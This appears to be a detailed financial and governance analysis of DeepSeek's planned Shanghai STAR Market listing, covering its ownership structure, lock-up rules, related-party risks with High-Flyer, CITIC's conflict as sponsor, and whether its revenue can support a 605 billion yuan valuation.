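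The rules on selling could restrict some investors more than their contracts do. Company law stops every shareholder from selling pre-IPO shares for a year after the listing. The exchange extends that to three years for whoever controls the company. If the company is unprofitable when it lists and stays unprofitable, the controller can't sell any shares for three full financial years, and can sell at most 2% of the company's shares in each of the next two. Regulators would probably apply the three-year rule to Chengli and Chengyan too, since Liang controls them.

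Guidance that China's securities regulator issued in 2021 also requires investors who acquire new shares in the 12 months before a listing application to keep them for three years from the purchase. The state AI fund reportedly negotiated its way out of a lock-up, but if DeepSeek applied before July 2027, this rule would still prevent the fund from selling its first-round shares until July 2029. The first-round investors' private lock-up would last even longer. If it started in June 2026, it would end in mid-2031, whereas a three-year ban after a 2027 listing would end in 2030. Their contracts could include a clause that releases them sooner if DeepSeek lists, but no report has mentioned one.

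Independent directors are the main check that a listing would add inside the company. They must make up at least a third of the board and cannot have ties to the company or its main shareholders that might affect their judgment. Shareholders elect them by cumulative voting, in which each share carries as many votes as there are seats and its owner can give them all to one candidate. With three seats to fill, a group needs just over a quarter of the shares voted to be sure of winning one. Public shareholders with 10% would fall short, so Liang can choose the independent directors as long as Chengce votes on behalf of the partnerships' investors. If those investors cast their own votes, they and the public would together have about 32%, enough to elect one director. Tencent could also nominate a candidate if it held its 4% directly, because the threshold for nominations is 1%.

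### High-Flyer's place in the company

*Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) correctly describes DeepSeek as funded by Liang's hedge fund, but the funding reveals little about who owns the company. *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (Eastmoney, 2026) lists the four shareholders on the register in August 2026: Liang, Cheng'en, Chengli and the state AI fund. None is a High-Flyer company, though High-Flyer could still have an interest through Cheng'en. The public percentages don't show whether it has one, partly because Liang's 67.4% might include shares he holds through High-Flyer companies.

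It is also unclear in what form High-Flyer's money reached DeepSeek. The company's registered capital was 1 million yuan in 2023 and 10 million at the beginning of 2026, a tiny fraction of what its research must have cost. High-Flyer may have provided the rest as extra capital, a loan or a gift, or let DeepSeek use its computers. If it was a loan, some of the new investors' money could be used to repay the hedge fund. The same uncertainty applies to Fire-Flyer II, the cluster that High-Flyer built, and to the staff. Eastmoney reported that the company made social-insurance payments for 46 people in 2025, whereas the R1 paper credited about 200 contributors. Most of them presumably worked for subsidiaries or other companies connected to Liang. DoNews' *梁文锋任职16家企业* (2026) counts 16 active companies linked to him.

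A listing would bring these dealings under rules on related parties, meaning people or firms close enough to a company to influence its decisions. DeepSeek would have to describe its past dealings with High-Flyer in its prospectus. After listing, a majority of its independent directors would have to approve any such deal large enough to require disclosure. The strongest protection would apply to the biggest deals, which would need a shareholder vote. Liang and any partnership he controls would have to abstain, leaving the decision almost entirely to public shareholders.

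However, shareholders must vote only on very large deals, worth at least roughly 1% of the company's assets or market value. If DeepSeek still had most of the 156.5 billion yuan it has raised, the threshold would be well over a billion yuan. High-Flyer built Fire-Flyer II for about a billion, so DeepSeek could perhaps buy the cluster without a shareholder vote.

### A trading firm with a market-moving relative

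High-Flyer makes its money by predicting share prices, and DeepSeek's announcements move them. R1 was the best-known case, but there was one closer to High-Flyer's own market in August 2025. When DeepSeek released V3.1, it mentioned that it had designed the model's number format for Chinese chips that were about to appear. The next day, shares in the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon rose by 20%, the most the exchange allows in a day. Anyone who knew the wording in advance could have made a large profit.

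There is no public evidence that High-Flyer has ever traded on such knowledge. Its high return in 2025 does not prove that it did, since Chinese quantitative funds generally had a good year. But outsiders cannot check, and the two companies share a founder and have shared staff.

Chinese insider-trading law is easier to apply to a listed company. It covers unpublished information that concerns the business of the company whose shares are traded or would strongly affect their price. Whether a DeepSeek release counts as inside information about Cambricon is debatable. If DeepSeek were listed, its unreleased models would plainly be inside information about DeepSeek, and Liang, as the person in control, would be an insider by definition.

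A listing would also create a new conflict of interest for High-Flyer. At anything like its private valuation, DeepSeek would be one of the largest companies on the STAR Market, so the indexes that High-Flyer's funds try to beat would probably include it. High-Flyer would then have to decide how much to hold of a company whose plans its own co-founder knows before other investors do. It could avoid trading DeepSeek's shares, though its funds would then track the index less closely. It would be much harder to keep its trading models away from every chipmaker and cloud company that DeepSeek can affect.

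Liang's financial interests are somewhat reassuring, because a scandal could cost him far more than a good trade would earn. His share of DeepSeek is worth about 408 billion yuan at the second round's price, while High-Flyer's estimated revenue for 2025 was about 5 billion. High-Flyer's other managers may not have the same incentive, since they may own no DeepSeek shares.

### Would Liang's control help the research or hurt other shareholders?

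Supporters of founder control can point to the months DeepSeek spent on V2's attention design and to its lack of interest in making money from R1's users. Voting shareholders who wanted early profits might have objected to both.

Evidence from other companies also suggests that going public can hurt research. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein compared American companies that completed an IPO with others that applied and then withdrew. To separate the effect of listing from other differences between the companies, Bernstein used stock-market swings just after they applied, which affected whether they went ahead but had little to do with the quality of their research. The companies that listed later produced patents that were cited less. The drop was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers who are hard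 to remove feel less pressure from the market. That fits the case for Liang's control, although patents are an imperfect measure of research at a lab that publishes its best work.

The case against starts with the fact that the other shareholders have no remedy if Liang uses the company for his own benefit. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick studied American companies with two classes of shares and found that they were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes. Liang has a great deal of both, but with a two-thirds economic interest he has much better reasons to look after the company than a founder who controls one with a tenth of the shares.

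Because Liang's stake in DeepSeek is only about two-thirds, he could still profit if it overpaid a company he owned outright. If it overpaid by 100 yuan, he would gain 100 yuan as the seller and bear about 67 yuan of the loss as a DeepSeek shareholder. After a 10% share offering, he would bear about 61 yuan. *Tunneling through intercorporate loans* (2010), by Jiang Guohua, Charles Lee and Heng Yue, showed that controlling shareholders had used loans to take billions of yuan out of hundreds of listed Chinese companies between 1996 and 2006. Regulators have since tightened the rules, and nothing suggests that Liang has done anything similar.

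When Liang took up all the new capital in April, the share of DeepSeek belonging to Cheng'en's other partners fell from about 15.7% to 10.5%. He may have paid a fair price, and they may have been happy to agree. If DeepSeek had been listed, he would have had to publish the price and let the other shareholders vote on it without him.

The related-party rules could protect small shareholders from that sort of deal without interfering in research or giving those shareholders a say over which models DeepSeek builds. The rules would not help if Liang changed his mind about research or if someone else took his place. He could sell his 99% of Chengce or leave it to an heir, and the votes of both partnerships would go with it unless their private agreements provide otherwise.

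## What does a STAR Market listing require, and how far has DeepSeek got?

DeepSeek is near the start of the route to the STAR Market. CITIC Securities had begun checking the company by September 2026, but by early December nobody had reported a filing for listing tutoring, the first step that would appear on the public record. Recent applicants took about a year to go from that filing to their first day of trading.

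### Conversion, checks and tutoring

DeepSeek has to become a company limited by shares before it can go public. In August the company register listed it as a limited liability company. To convert, DeepSeek needs its shareholders to approve the change and an auditor to work out its net assets, which it then divides into shares.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Offering Requirements* set a minimum of three years of continuous operation. Under the national regulator's IPO rules, the China Securities Regulatory Commission's *首次公开发行股票注册管理办法* (2023), a limited liability company that converts into a joint-stock company at the book value of its assets can count its years before the conversion. DeepSeek was registered in July 2023, so it could not have applied before July 2026, the month in which Bloomberg reported its IPO preparations.

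The exchange also requires an applicant to have its own assets, staff and finances. That may take DeepSeek some work, because it began with staff on loan from High-Flyer and used the fund's computers. The same person must have controlled the company for two years, as Liang Wenfeng probably has. There must also have been no major adverse changes among its directors, senior managers or core technical staff in that time. Applicants name their own core technical staff, so the researchers who left for rivals count only if DeepSeek would have named them, though the exchange could still ask about them.

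Every IPO needs a sponsor, a securities firm that investigates the company, vouches for its application and is liable for the quality of those checks. Reuters first reported on 9 September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC. Its two sources said DeepSeek wanted to begin the IPO process before the end of the year, but the timing, size and target valuation were undecided. Neither company responded to Reuters.

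The same afternoon, the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald reported that a person with knowledge of the matter had confirmed the news. JRJ's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026), which relayed the report, said CITIC had started due diligence (the sponsor's investigation of the company's business, accounts and ownership) but had not yet signed a tutoring agreement with DeepSeek. The claim that DeepSeek hired CITIC is therefore fairly well supported, though only by anonymous sources.

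In listing tutoring, the sponsor teaches the company's managers and main owners their legal duties and helps the company put its governance, accounting and internal controls in order. The regulator's local office, in DeepSeek's case the one for Zhejiang province, supervises the work. At the end, the office assesses how well the sponsor tutored the company, but under the regulator's tutoring rules it does not decide whether the company qualifies for a listing. The current rules took effect in March 2024, according to the China Securities Regulatory Commission's *中国证券监督管理委员会公告〔2024〕2号* (2024).

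A sponsor must file the tutoring agreement with the regulator's local office within five working days of signing it, and tutoring normally lasts at least three months. The regulator publishes the filings on its website, where Chinese financial journalists watch for them. A filing from DeepSeek would be major news, so the lack of any report is good evidence that DeepSeek had not filed. DeepSeek may still have signed an agreement in the last few days, or CITIC may have done much of the preparation without one.

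### Three years of accounts

The prospectus, which describes a company to potential shareholders, must include audited accounts for the last three years. Bloomberg reported in July that DeepSeek was working with an accounting firm to finish its accounts by the end of December, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO*. DeepSeek planned to apply to list around the end of the year or in early 2027.

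Accounts that are ready by the end of December cannot cover the whole of 2026. They could run to the end of September, but a Chinese prospectus can normally use accounts for only six months after their end date, so these would expire at the end of March 2027. The regulator can allow up to three more months in special cases. If DeepSeek still has three months of tutoring ahead, it will probably have to apply with accounts for the full year 2026, which would be valid until the end of June 2027.

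DeepSeek has reportedly chosen Yan Wentao as its first chief financial officer. The head of finance is a senior manager under Chinese company law and has to sign the accounts in the prospectus. The choice is consistent with preparing to apply for a listing, but DeepSeek would need a finance chief anyway after just raising 156.5 billion yuan.

The hardest part of preparing DeepSeek's accounts may be reconstructing what it cost to run while High-Flyer funded it. An auditor will want the accounts to include those costs, with a fair charge for anything High-Flyer supplied free.

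### The admission standards

An applicant to the STAR Market has to meet one of five financial standards. Only the first asks for a profit.

| Standard | Minimum expected market value | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion yuan | Profits in both of the last two years, totalling at least 50 million yuan; or a profit in the last year and revenue of at least 100 million |
| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the last year; research spending of at least 15% of three years' revenue |
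| Third | 2 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last year; operating cash flow of at least 100 million over three years |
| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last year |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | No minimum revenue; a large market, early results, a clear technical advantage and any necessary state approvals |

The STAR Market admitted 54 unprofitable companies in its first six years, and 22 of them later made a profit, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025). Twenty drug developers had listed under the fifth standard, which suits companies that spend years on research before they have anything to sell. In June 2025 the national regulator opened that standard to AI, commercial space flight and other new industries.

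On 18 June 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange explained how it would apply the fifth standard to developers of large AI models, in *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号* (Guideline No. 10). An applicant's main business must be developing such models itself, providing them as a service or building applications on them. When it applies, it must already have released at least one model that customers use on a large scale. In its English announcement, *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026), the exchange called this strong evidence of a viable business model.

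Under Guideline No. 10, an applicant can also show its scale by giving its number of users, how often customers call its models, and its download rankings in the main AI communities. To show technical advantage, it can cite its models' size, safety and recent rankings in Chinese and foreign tests, or show that it leads a national AI project. DeepSeek should do well on most of these, and its open weights give it an advantage in the download rankings.

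The commercial conditions may be less comfortable for Liang. An applicant needs a definite plan for making money from its models, and the exchange will reject it if its commercial prospects are clearly inadequate. Liang refused outside money for years because he feared investors would push for quick sales and a listing, according to Zhejiang Online's *潮声丨DeepSeek首轮融资，谁是这场资本盛宴的座上宾？* (2026). The exchange does not require quick sales, but DeepSeek would have to publish its plan in the prospectus, and shareholders could later compare it with the results.

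The exchange also counts investment by experienced institutions as an important sign of an applicant's standing, according to its drafting note to the guideline. DeepSeek had no such investors at the start of 2026 and now has dozens. It began looking for them in April, before the guideline appeared, so the guideline cannot have been its original reason for seeking them.

DeepSeek may not need the fifth standard. Its revenue had reportedly reached an annual rate of $1 billion by September, or about 560 million yuan a month. One month at that rate would satisfy the fourth standard's revenue test for the whole year. The figure comes from press reports and is unaudited, but DeepSeek's revenue would have to be far below it to fail the test in 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that the fifth standard was meant for what the exchange calls high-quality AI firms without "a certain scale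 of revenue". For DeepSeek, Guideline No. 10 is probably more useful as a sign that the authorities want such companies to list in Shanghai, and as a preview of the questions the exchange would ask.

### From the application to the first trade

After tutoring ends, the sponsor submits the application and the exchange publishes the prospectus. The exchange then sends the company written questions, usually in two or more rounds, and publishes them with the answers. If an exchange committee votes to approve the application, the exchange sends it to the national regulator, which has 20 working days to register the offering or refuse. The time limits don't count the weeks a company spends answering questions, so a slow or evasive applicant can take much longer.

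Since 2025, some technology companies have been able to ask the exchange to review a draft application privately if early publicity would harm their business. The memory-chip maker CXMT did this, and its first correspondence with the reviewers became public only when its formal application did. DeepSeek might well do the same because its chip supply is so sensitive. It would still have to go through tutoring, so a private review would not hide its listing plans.

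After registration, the company and its underwriters invite bids from institutional investors and set a price. Registration lasts a year, so a company can wait if the market is weak. The shares have no daily price limit for their first five days of trading. When the chip designer Moore Threads listed in December 2025, its shares closed the first day at more than five times the issue price. Moore Threads received only the issue price, so the gain went to the investors who had bought shares in the offering.

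A DeepSeek offering would have to be very large. The exchange normally requires a company to sell at least 25% of its shares to the public, or 10% if it has more than 400 million yuan of share capital. DeepSeek has only about 20 million yuan of registered capital, but it can easily pass that threshold by converting some of the money investors paid into share capital. At the second round's valuation of about 605 billion yuan, issuing new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company would raise about 67 billion yuan ($10 billion). That is more than CXMT raised, and close to the 68.5 billion yuan that Agricultural Bank of China raised in Shanghai in 2010, which was for many years the largest IPO on a mainland exchange.

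### When DeepSeek could list

Three recent technology listings give an idea of the pace. MetaX, like Moore Threads, designs AI chips.

| Company | Tutoring filed | Application accepted | Trading began | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | November 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 13 months |
| MetaX | January 2025 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 11 months |
| CXMT | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | 12 months |

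The robot maker Unitree, which is also in Hangzhou and also hired CITIC, took about as long. It filed for tutoring in July 2025 and won the exchange committee's approval on 1 June 2026. These companies all had strong official support, so their speed is not a reliable guide to how the exchange treats an average applicant.

Reports differ on when DeepSeek aims to list. In July, TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* cited a foreign report that the company hoped to start trading sometime in 2027. Other reports have given early 2027 or the second quarter.

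If DeepSeek filed for tutoring at the end of December, it could normally apply in April at the earliest. Moore Threads and MetaX took a little over five months from acceptance to trading, and at that pace DeepSeek would list in September or later. It could list in the second quarter only with exceptional treatment. The chipmaker SMIC set a precedent in 2020, when it went from acceptance to trading in under seven weeks. But SMIC had been publishing accounts for years as a Hong Kong-listed company, whereas DeepSeek has never published any.

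Early 2027 looks realistic for the application but not for the listing itself, and even the application would require the local office to accept a short tutoring period. Some of the reports may have confused the two dates. DeepSeek may also have fallen behind its July plan because the second funding round took longer than expected. Its new investors appeared on the company register only on 17 November, and a company normally settles who its shareholders are before it converts.

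### Why Shanghai?

DeepSeek has not explained why it prefers Shanghai to Hong Kong, where Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax listed in January. One difference is that those two companies had to choose earlier. Before going to Hong Kong, Z.ai had planned a mainland listing and filed for tutoring in Beijing in April 2025. At that time, no AI developer had used the fifth standard, and Guideline No. 10 was more than a year away.

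Hong Kong still has advantages for a company that wants money quickly. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has filed confidentially to list there, Reuters reported. In July, Z.ai sold 19.78 million new shares for about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That works out at almost HK$1,590 a share, nearly 14 times the price at its IPO six months earlier. A company listed in Shanghai normally has to wait 18 months after raising money before its board can approve another issue, or six months if it has spent most of the proceeds, and the exchange and the regulator then review the issue. DeepSeek would therefore find it harder to raise more money from shareholders in Shanghai than in Hong Kong.

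A higher share price does not clearly explain the choice either, since Hong Kong investors have evidently been willing, at least for a while, to pay a great deal for a Chinese AI developer. According to JRJ's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026), Z.ai's shares rose from HK$116.20 to a peak of HK$2,980, which took the company's market value above HK$1 trillion. By 9 September its value had fallen to about $54 billion, less than half the peak, according to Reuters.

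Politics and ownership are better explanations. DeepSeek is a symbol of Chinese technology, and its large investors now include state-owned companies. Its known backers are nearly all mainland institutions, which can sell Shanghai shares for yuan without going through a foreign stock exchange. The authorities changed the rules to bring companies like DeepSeek to the STAR Market, and it would be awkward if the best known of those companies listed elsewhere. DeepSeek also has some links with the market already. Funds under DeepSeek put about 175 million yuan into CXMT's share offering and 141 million into Unitree's, according to JRJ's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026).

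DeepSeek could list in Shanghai now and add a Hong Kong listing later if it wanted foreign currency or faster fundraising. Many mainland companies have shares on both exchanges. DeepSeek's willingness to start with the slower exchange suggests that it is not short of cash.

### CITIC as adviser and shareholder

As sponsor of the planned listing, CITIC Securities would have to tell the exchange whether DeepSeek is fit to list, but it also owns part of the company. Its investment arm paid about 8 billion yuan in the second funding round for about 7.7% of the partnership Hangzhou Chengyan, which gives it an indirect stake of about 1.3% in DeepSeek.

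Chinese rules allow a sponsor to own shares in the applicant, within limits. Under the China Securities Regulatory Commission's *证券发行上市保荐业务管理办法* (2023), a sponsor that owns shares directly or through important affiliates must review the conflict of interest and disclose it. If disclosure is not enough, an unconnected securities firm must join as the lead sponsor. The regulator's guidance sets the threshold at 7% of the applicant. CITIC would be well below it even if the exchange counted the stake CITIC holds through the partnership.

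The timing of the investment could be a bigger problem. The Securities Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body, bars a securities firm's investment subsidiaries from buying into a company once the firm has signed on as the company's IPO adviser or started that work, whichever comes first. CITIC had started due diligence by 9 September, according to 21st Century Business Herald. Caijing reported that investors in the second round were due to sign in late August, but the Wall Street Journal did not report the round complete until 22 October.

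None of the reports gives the date when CITIC's subsidiary committed its money. The investment probably complied with the rule if the subsidiary committed in August and the advisory work began afterwards, but would seem to have broken it if the subsidiary signed later. CITIC is one of China's most experienced sponsors and must know the rule, so it may have a good explanation, but the exchange would have good reason to ask for it.

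Even if the investment was allowed, it gives CITIC a large financial interest in DeepSeek's share price. A 10% rise in the company's value would add about 800 million yuan to the stake. An underwriting fee of 1% on a 67 billion yuan offering would be about 670 million, shared with any other underwriters. The stake could make CITIC less willing to delay the listing over a problem in the accounts. But CITIC would have to hold its shares for at least a year after the IPO, and probably for three, so it would gain little from a high price that collapsed when the problem came out.

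STAR Market sponsors must also risk money on the price they help to set. Under the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所首次公开发行证券发行与承销业务实施细则（2025年修订）* (2025), a subsidiary of the sponsor must buy between 2% and 5% of the offering at the issue price and keep the shares for two years. For the largest offerings the purchase is 2%, capped at 1 billion yuan. This discourages a sponsor from setting the price too high, because its own subsidiary would overpay. The effect would be weak for CITIC, since the compulsory purchase would be worth only an eighth of what it has already invested. DeepSeek could deal with much of the conflict by hiring a second, unconnected sponsor, as CXMT did when it used two securities firms for its IPO.

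## Can DeepSeek's business support its valuation?

DeepSeek's business could probably support a listed company, but not yet one worth 605 billion yuan ($90 billion). In September 2026 its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year, so investors in the second round valued it at about 90 times annual sales. They were betting that DeepSeek would sell far more, or that it would reach AGI.

### What is known of the accounts

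Most of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's accounts comes from The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, which cites two people with knowledge of the company's finances. They put revenue for January to July 2026 at about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times that of all of 2025. DeepSeek's net loss for the same seven months was about 715 million yuan, according to Zhidongxi's summary of the report, *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). It lost 935 million yuan in all of 2025.

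DeepSeek lost about 102 million yuan a month in the first seven months of 2026, up from 78 million a month in 2025. Zhang wrote in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* that the loss was narrowing, but that compares the total for those seven months with the total for all of 2025.

The two people also said that DeepSeek's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was 82.9% for the API and 44.6% for the company overall. Since nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API, the gap suggests that roughly 38% of revenue went on the direct costs of its other services.

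| January to July 2026 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 475 |
| Direct cost of the API, at 17.1% of revenue | about 81 |
| Other direct costs | about 182 |
| Gross profit | about 212 |
| Research, staff and everything else, minus other income | about 927 |
| Net loss | about 715 |

Most of the other direct costs are probably for the free chat app, which has no advertising and earns nothing. If so, the app cost more than twice as much to run as the service that customers pay for. According to the leaked record discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang Wenfeng told investors in May that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products in 2025 but kept them because their users were so loyal.

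DeepSeek also spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in those seven months, including renting servers and buying chips and other equipment, compared with 1.2 billion in all of 2025. The spending could be 15 times the reported loss because a company spreads the price of a machine over the years it expects to use it. If the whole 11 billion yuan had gone on equipment with a five-year life, it would eventually add about 180 million yuan a month to DeepSeek's costs. All the costs in the table's "everything else" row came to only about 130 million a month, so most of the new spending had evidently not yet been counted as a cost by July.

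### How 475 million yuan fits with $1 billion a year

In mid-July, The Information reported that DeepSeek's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had recently reached between $400 million and $500 million. By late September it was $1 billion, a figure Liang gave to investors, according to 199IT's *The Information：DeepSeek年化收入10亿美元，增长一倍以上* (2026).

| Period | Revenue per month |
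|---|---|
| 2025, average | about 4 million yuan |
| January to July 2026, average | about 68 million yuan |
| Rate reported in mid-July | 224 to 280 million yuan |
| Rate reported in late September | about 560 million yuan |

If July as a whole matched the rate reported that month, DeepSeek earned 195 to 251 million yuan in the first half of the year, or 33 to 42 million a month. This is consistent with very fast growth. If revenue grew by the same factor *g* every month to reach *L* in July, the seven-month total is *L*(1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + … + 1/*g*⁶). For that total to be 475 million yuan, *g* has to be about 1.9 if July's revenue was 224 million, or about 2.4 if it was 280 million. A factor of 1.9 is more plausible because it implies revenue of about 5 million yuan in January, just above the 2025 monthly average, whereas 2.4 implies only 1.4 million. Growth was probably less smooth than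 this, with a jump when developers took up the V4 models.

The figures are harder to reconcile if the rate reported in July was for June. Assuming sales didn't fall in July, the two months would have brought in at least 448 million yuan, leaving no more than 27 million for January to May. At the top of the reported range, June and July alone would exceed the seven-month total. The people who spoke to The Information were therefore probably annualizing a few weeks' sales from late June and early July, or else the true annual rate was close to $400 million.

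By September, DeepSeek was earning more in one month than it had in the first seven months of the year. Some of that came from higher prices, as The Information noted. On 17 August, DeepSeek raised its API prices and began charging twice as much at peak times as off-peak. For V4-Flash, its smaller model, the price per million output tokens rose from 2 yuan to 9 yuan at peak times and 4.5 yuan off-peak. For V4-Pro, the larger model, it rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 off-peak.

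Revenue rose to between 2 and 2.5 times its July level. Almost all the listed prices at least doubled, even off-peak, so higher prices alone could explain the increase. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had not lost customers and that demand was still strong, but those customers could still be using the models less or moving their work to off-peak hours. If the $1 billion figure was based on August, when the new prices applied for only half the month, growth in use could explain more of the increase.

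If DeepSeek kept earning 560 million yuan a month until December, its revenue for 2026 would be a little over 3 billion yuan, or between $450 million and $490 million. In May, Liang talked of earning "a few hundred million US dollars" from business customers this year, according to The Low Down's translation of the leaked transcript, which seems about right.

### How DeepSeek makes money from a model anyone can download

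The MIT licence lets anyone run DeepSeek's models without paying DeepSeek, so the company wins paying customers mainly by running the models more cheaply than those customers could themselves.

Serving more customers is one way to lower the cost. A chip must read the model's parameters from memory at each step, but one read can serve many customers at once. A service with heavy traffic can keep its chips busy, whereas a company running the same model for its own staff pays for hardware that sits idle at night. DeepSeek's off-peak discount is meant to attract more traffic during its own quiet hours.

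Caching saves even more. When a request begins with text that the model has recently processed, DeepSeek can reuse the stored results and process only the new text. This happens constantly in software development, where an agent sends the same long file or conversation back to the model at every step. At peak times, V4-Flash's customers pay 3 yuan per million tokens of new input and 0.1 yuan per million tokens of cached input. DeepSeek has worked for years to shrink the stored results, starting with V2's attention design, so it can keep more of them.

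An older figure suggests that the reported API margin of 82.9% is realistic. In February 2025, DeepSeek published an analysis of the cost of running its models. It estimated that DeepSeek would have earned $562,027 on an average day, a profit of 545% over cost, if it had charged R1's full price for all use of its models, including free use. ChinaTalk describes this as what R1's API actually earned, but at that rate DeepSeek would have passed its reported revenue for the whole of 2025 in less than two weeks. A profit of 545% over cost is the same as 84.5% of revenue, which is close to the margin reported for 2026.

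Both figures ultimately come from DeepSeek, though, and they would be too high if they left out computing power that High-Flyer supplied free or cheaply.

A margin that high should also attract competitors. At DeepSeek's prices before August, another company could have run the same downloaded model at nearly six times DeepSeek's cost and still broken even, and after the price rise its costs could have been higher still. Yet DeepSeek reportedly kept its customers. Other hosts may not have enough chips, or customers may trust the developer to run its own model properly. Neither advantage is certain to last. As long as DeepSeek publishes the weights of its best models, other companies can offer them too, which limits what DeepSeek can charge.

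### DeepSeek beside Z.ai and MiniMax

The only close comparisons on the stock market are Z.ai and MiniMax, which published their first half-year results as listed companies in August. Z.ai's figures in the table below are from Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). MiniMax's are from Bu's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*, except for its annualised revenue. Its founder, Yan Junjie, gave that figure at a results meeting covered by Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026).

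| | DeepSeek | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | January to July | January to June | January to June |
| Revenue | $71 million | $142 million | $117 million |
| Net loss | $106 million | $308 million | $358 million |
| Gross margin | 44.6% | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Annualised revenue | $1 billion (September) | $1.6 billion (August) | over $800 million (August) |

Sales rose sharply at DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax during the summer. Z.ai's revenue for August, about 900 million yuan, was nearly as much as its revenue for the first half of the year. Its rivals' growth makes the jump in DeepSeek's revenue easier to believe, and suggests that all three companies benefited from a boom in the use of AI for programming. The annualised figures for Z.ai and MiniMax come from their managers, not their accounts, so they are no better audited than DeepSeek's.

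Z.ai's market value was HK$556.4 billion (about $71 billion) on 31 August, or 44 times its annualised revenue. By 9 September it had fallen to about $54 billion, or 34 times. MiniMax's ratio seems to be lower. Its shares were trading at HK$314 on 27 August, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss*. At that price, the roughly 305 million shares it had after its January IPO would be worth about $12 billion, or 15 times its annualised revenue. Any shares issued since would raise the ratio.

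DeepSeek's ratio of 90 is therefore at least twice Z.ai's. (DeepSeek's ratio would be about 180 using July's revenue, but that figure is out of date.) The second-round investors accepted an even higher ratio than 90 when they discussed the price. By early August, DeepSeek was already asking for a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan, at least 148 times the annualised revenue reported in July. Revenue then doubled while the price stayed the same.

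DeepSeek looks much less expensive if its margins are right. Z.ai keeps only 24.6% of its API revenue as gross profit, or about $390 million on $1.6 billion of sales, while DeepSeek would keep about $830 million on $1 billion. On that basis, investors paid about 110 times DeepSeek's annualised gross profit on the API, while Z.ai was worth about 140 times its own even after the fall in September. But DeepSeek's API margin is unaudited, and if an auditor put it closer to 50%, the valuation would be about 180 times gross profit.

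Some investors said that current cash flow was a poor basis for pricing an AI developer, and that its future models and its chance of reaching AGI mattered more, according to ifeng's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026). They may not have considered gross profit at all. Nobody could use DeepSeek's accounts to prove them wrong in the short term. But while the first-round investors reportedly agreed to hold their shares for five years, people who buy shares on an exchange can change their minds and sell on any trading day.

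### Liang's answer on public shareholders

At the May meeting, an investor asked Liang how he would balance AGI research against the demands of public shareholders. According to the leaked transcript, he replied that DeepSeek could do both. He said the company would not be far from a net profit after another year's growth in sales to businesses. If technical progress stopped, he said, DeepSeek would put all its effort into its API service and do it well, and "selling APIs could support a listed company".

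The part about profit looks realistic. At September's revenue and the margins reported for January to July, DeepSeek would have made a gross profit of about 440 million yuan a month after paying for the free app. Its other costs had averaged about 130 million a month, and its new equipment might add another 180 million. DeepSeek may therefore already have been profitable in September, unless its spending on research and staff had grown by more than about 100 million yuan a month. That spending may well have grown that much, because the company had just raised a great deal of money for it.

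Liang's fallback would support a much smaller company than the one investors have paid for. Suppose DeepSeek stopped improving its models and shareholders valued it at 30 times its yearly profit, which is generous for a business without a growing technical lead. To be worth 605 billion yuan, it would need a profit of about 20 billion yuan a year, three times its annualised revenue in September. If it kept 20% of its revenue as profit, it would need yearly sales of about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion.

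That figure isn't absurd for an AI company. According to Zhidongxi, Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion in August and OpenAI's had reached $40 billion. But DeepSeek would have to sell far more computing to earn the same amount, because its prices are low. Even after the August rise, V4-Pro's output cost less than a sixth of the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.

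DeepSeek doesn't have the chips to do that now. Liang said in September that it used more than 70% of its computing power to train new models and less than 30% to serve users. If it stopped training and sold all its computing power at the same prices, it could roughly triple its revenue, to somewhat over $3 billion. More chips would be expensive. TMTPost reported that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 19 million yuan in China in October, up from 15 million and more than five times the price in most countries. According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked record, Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the larger internet companies received.

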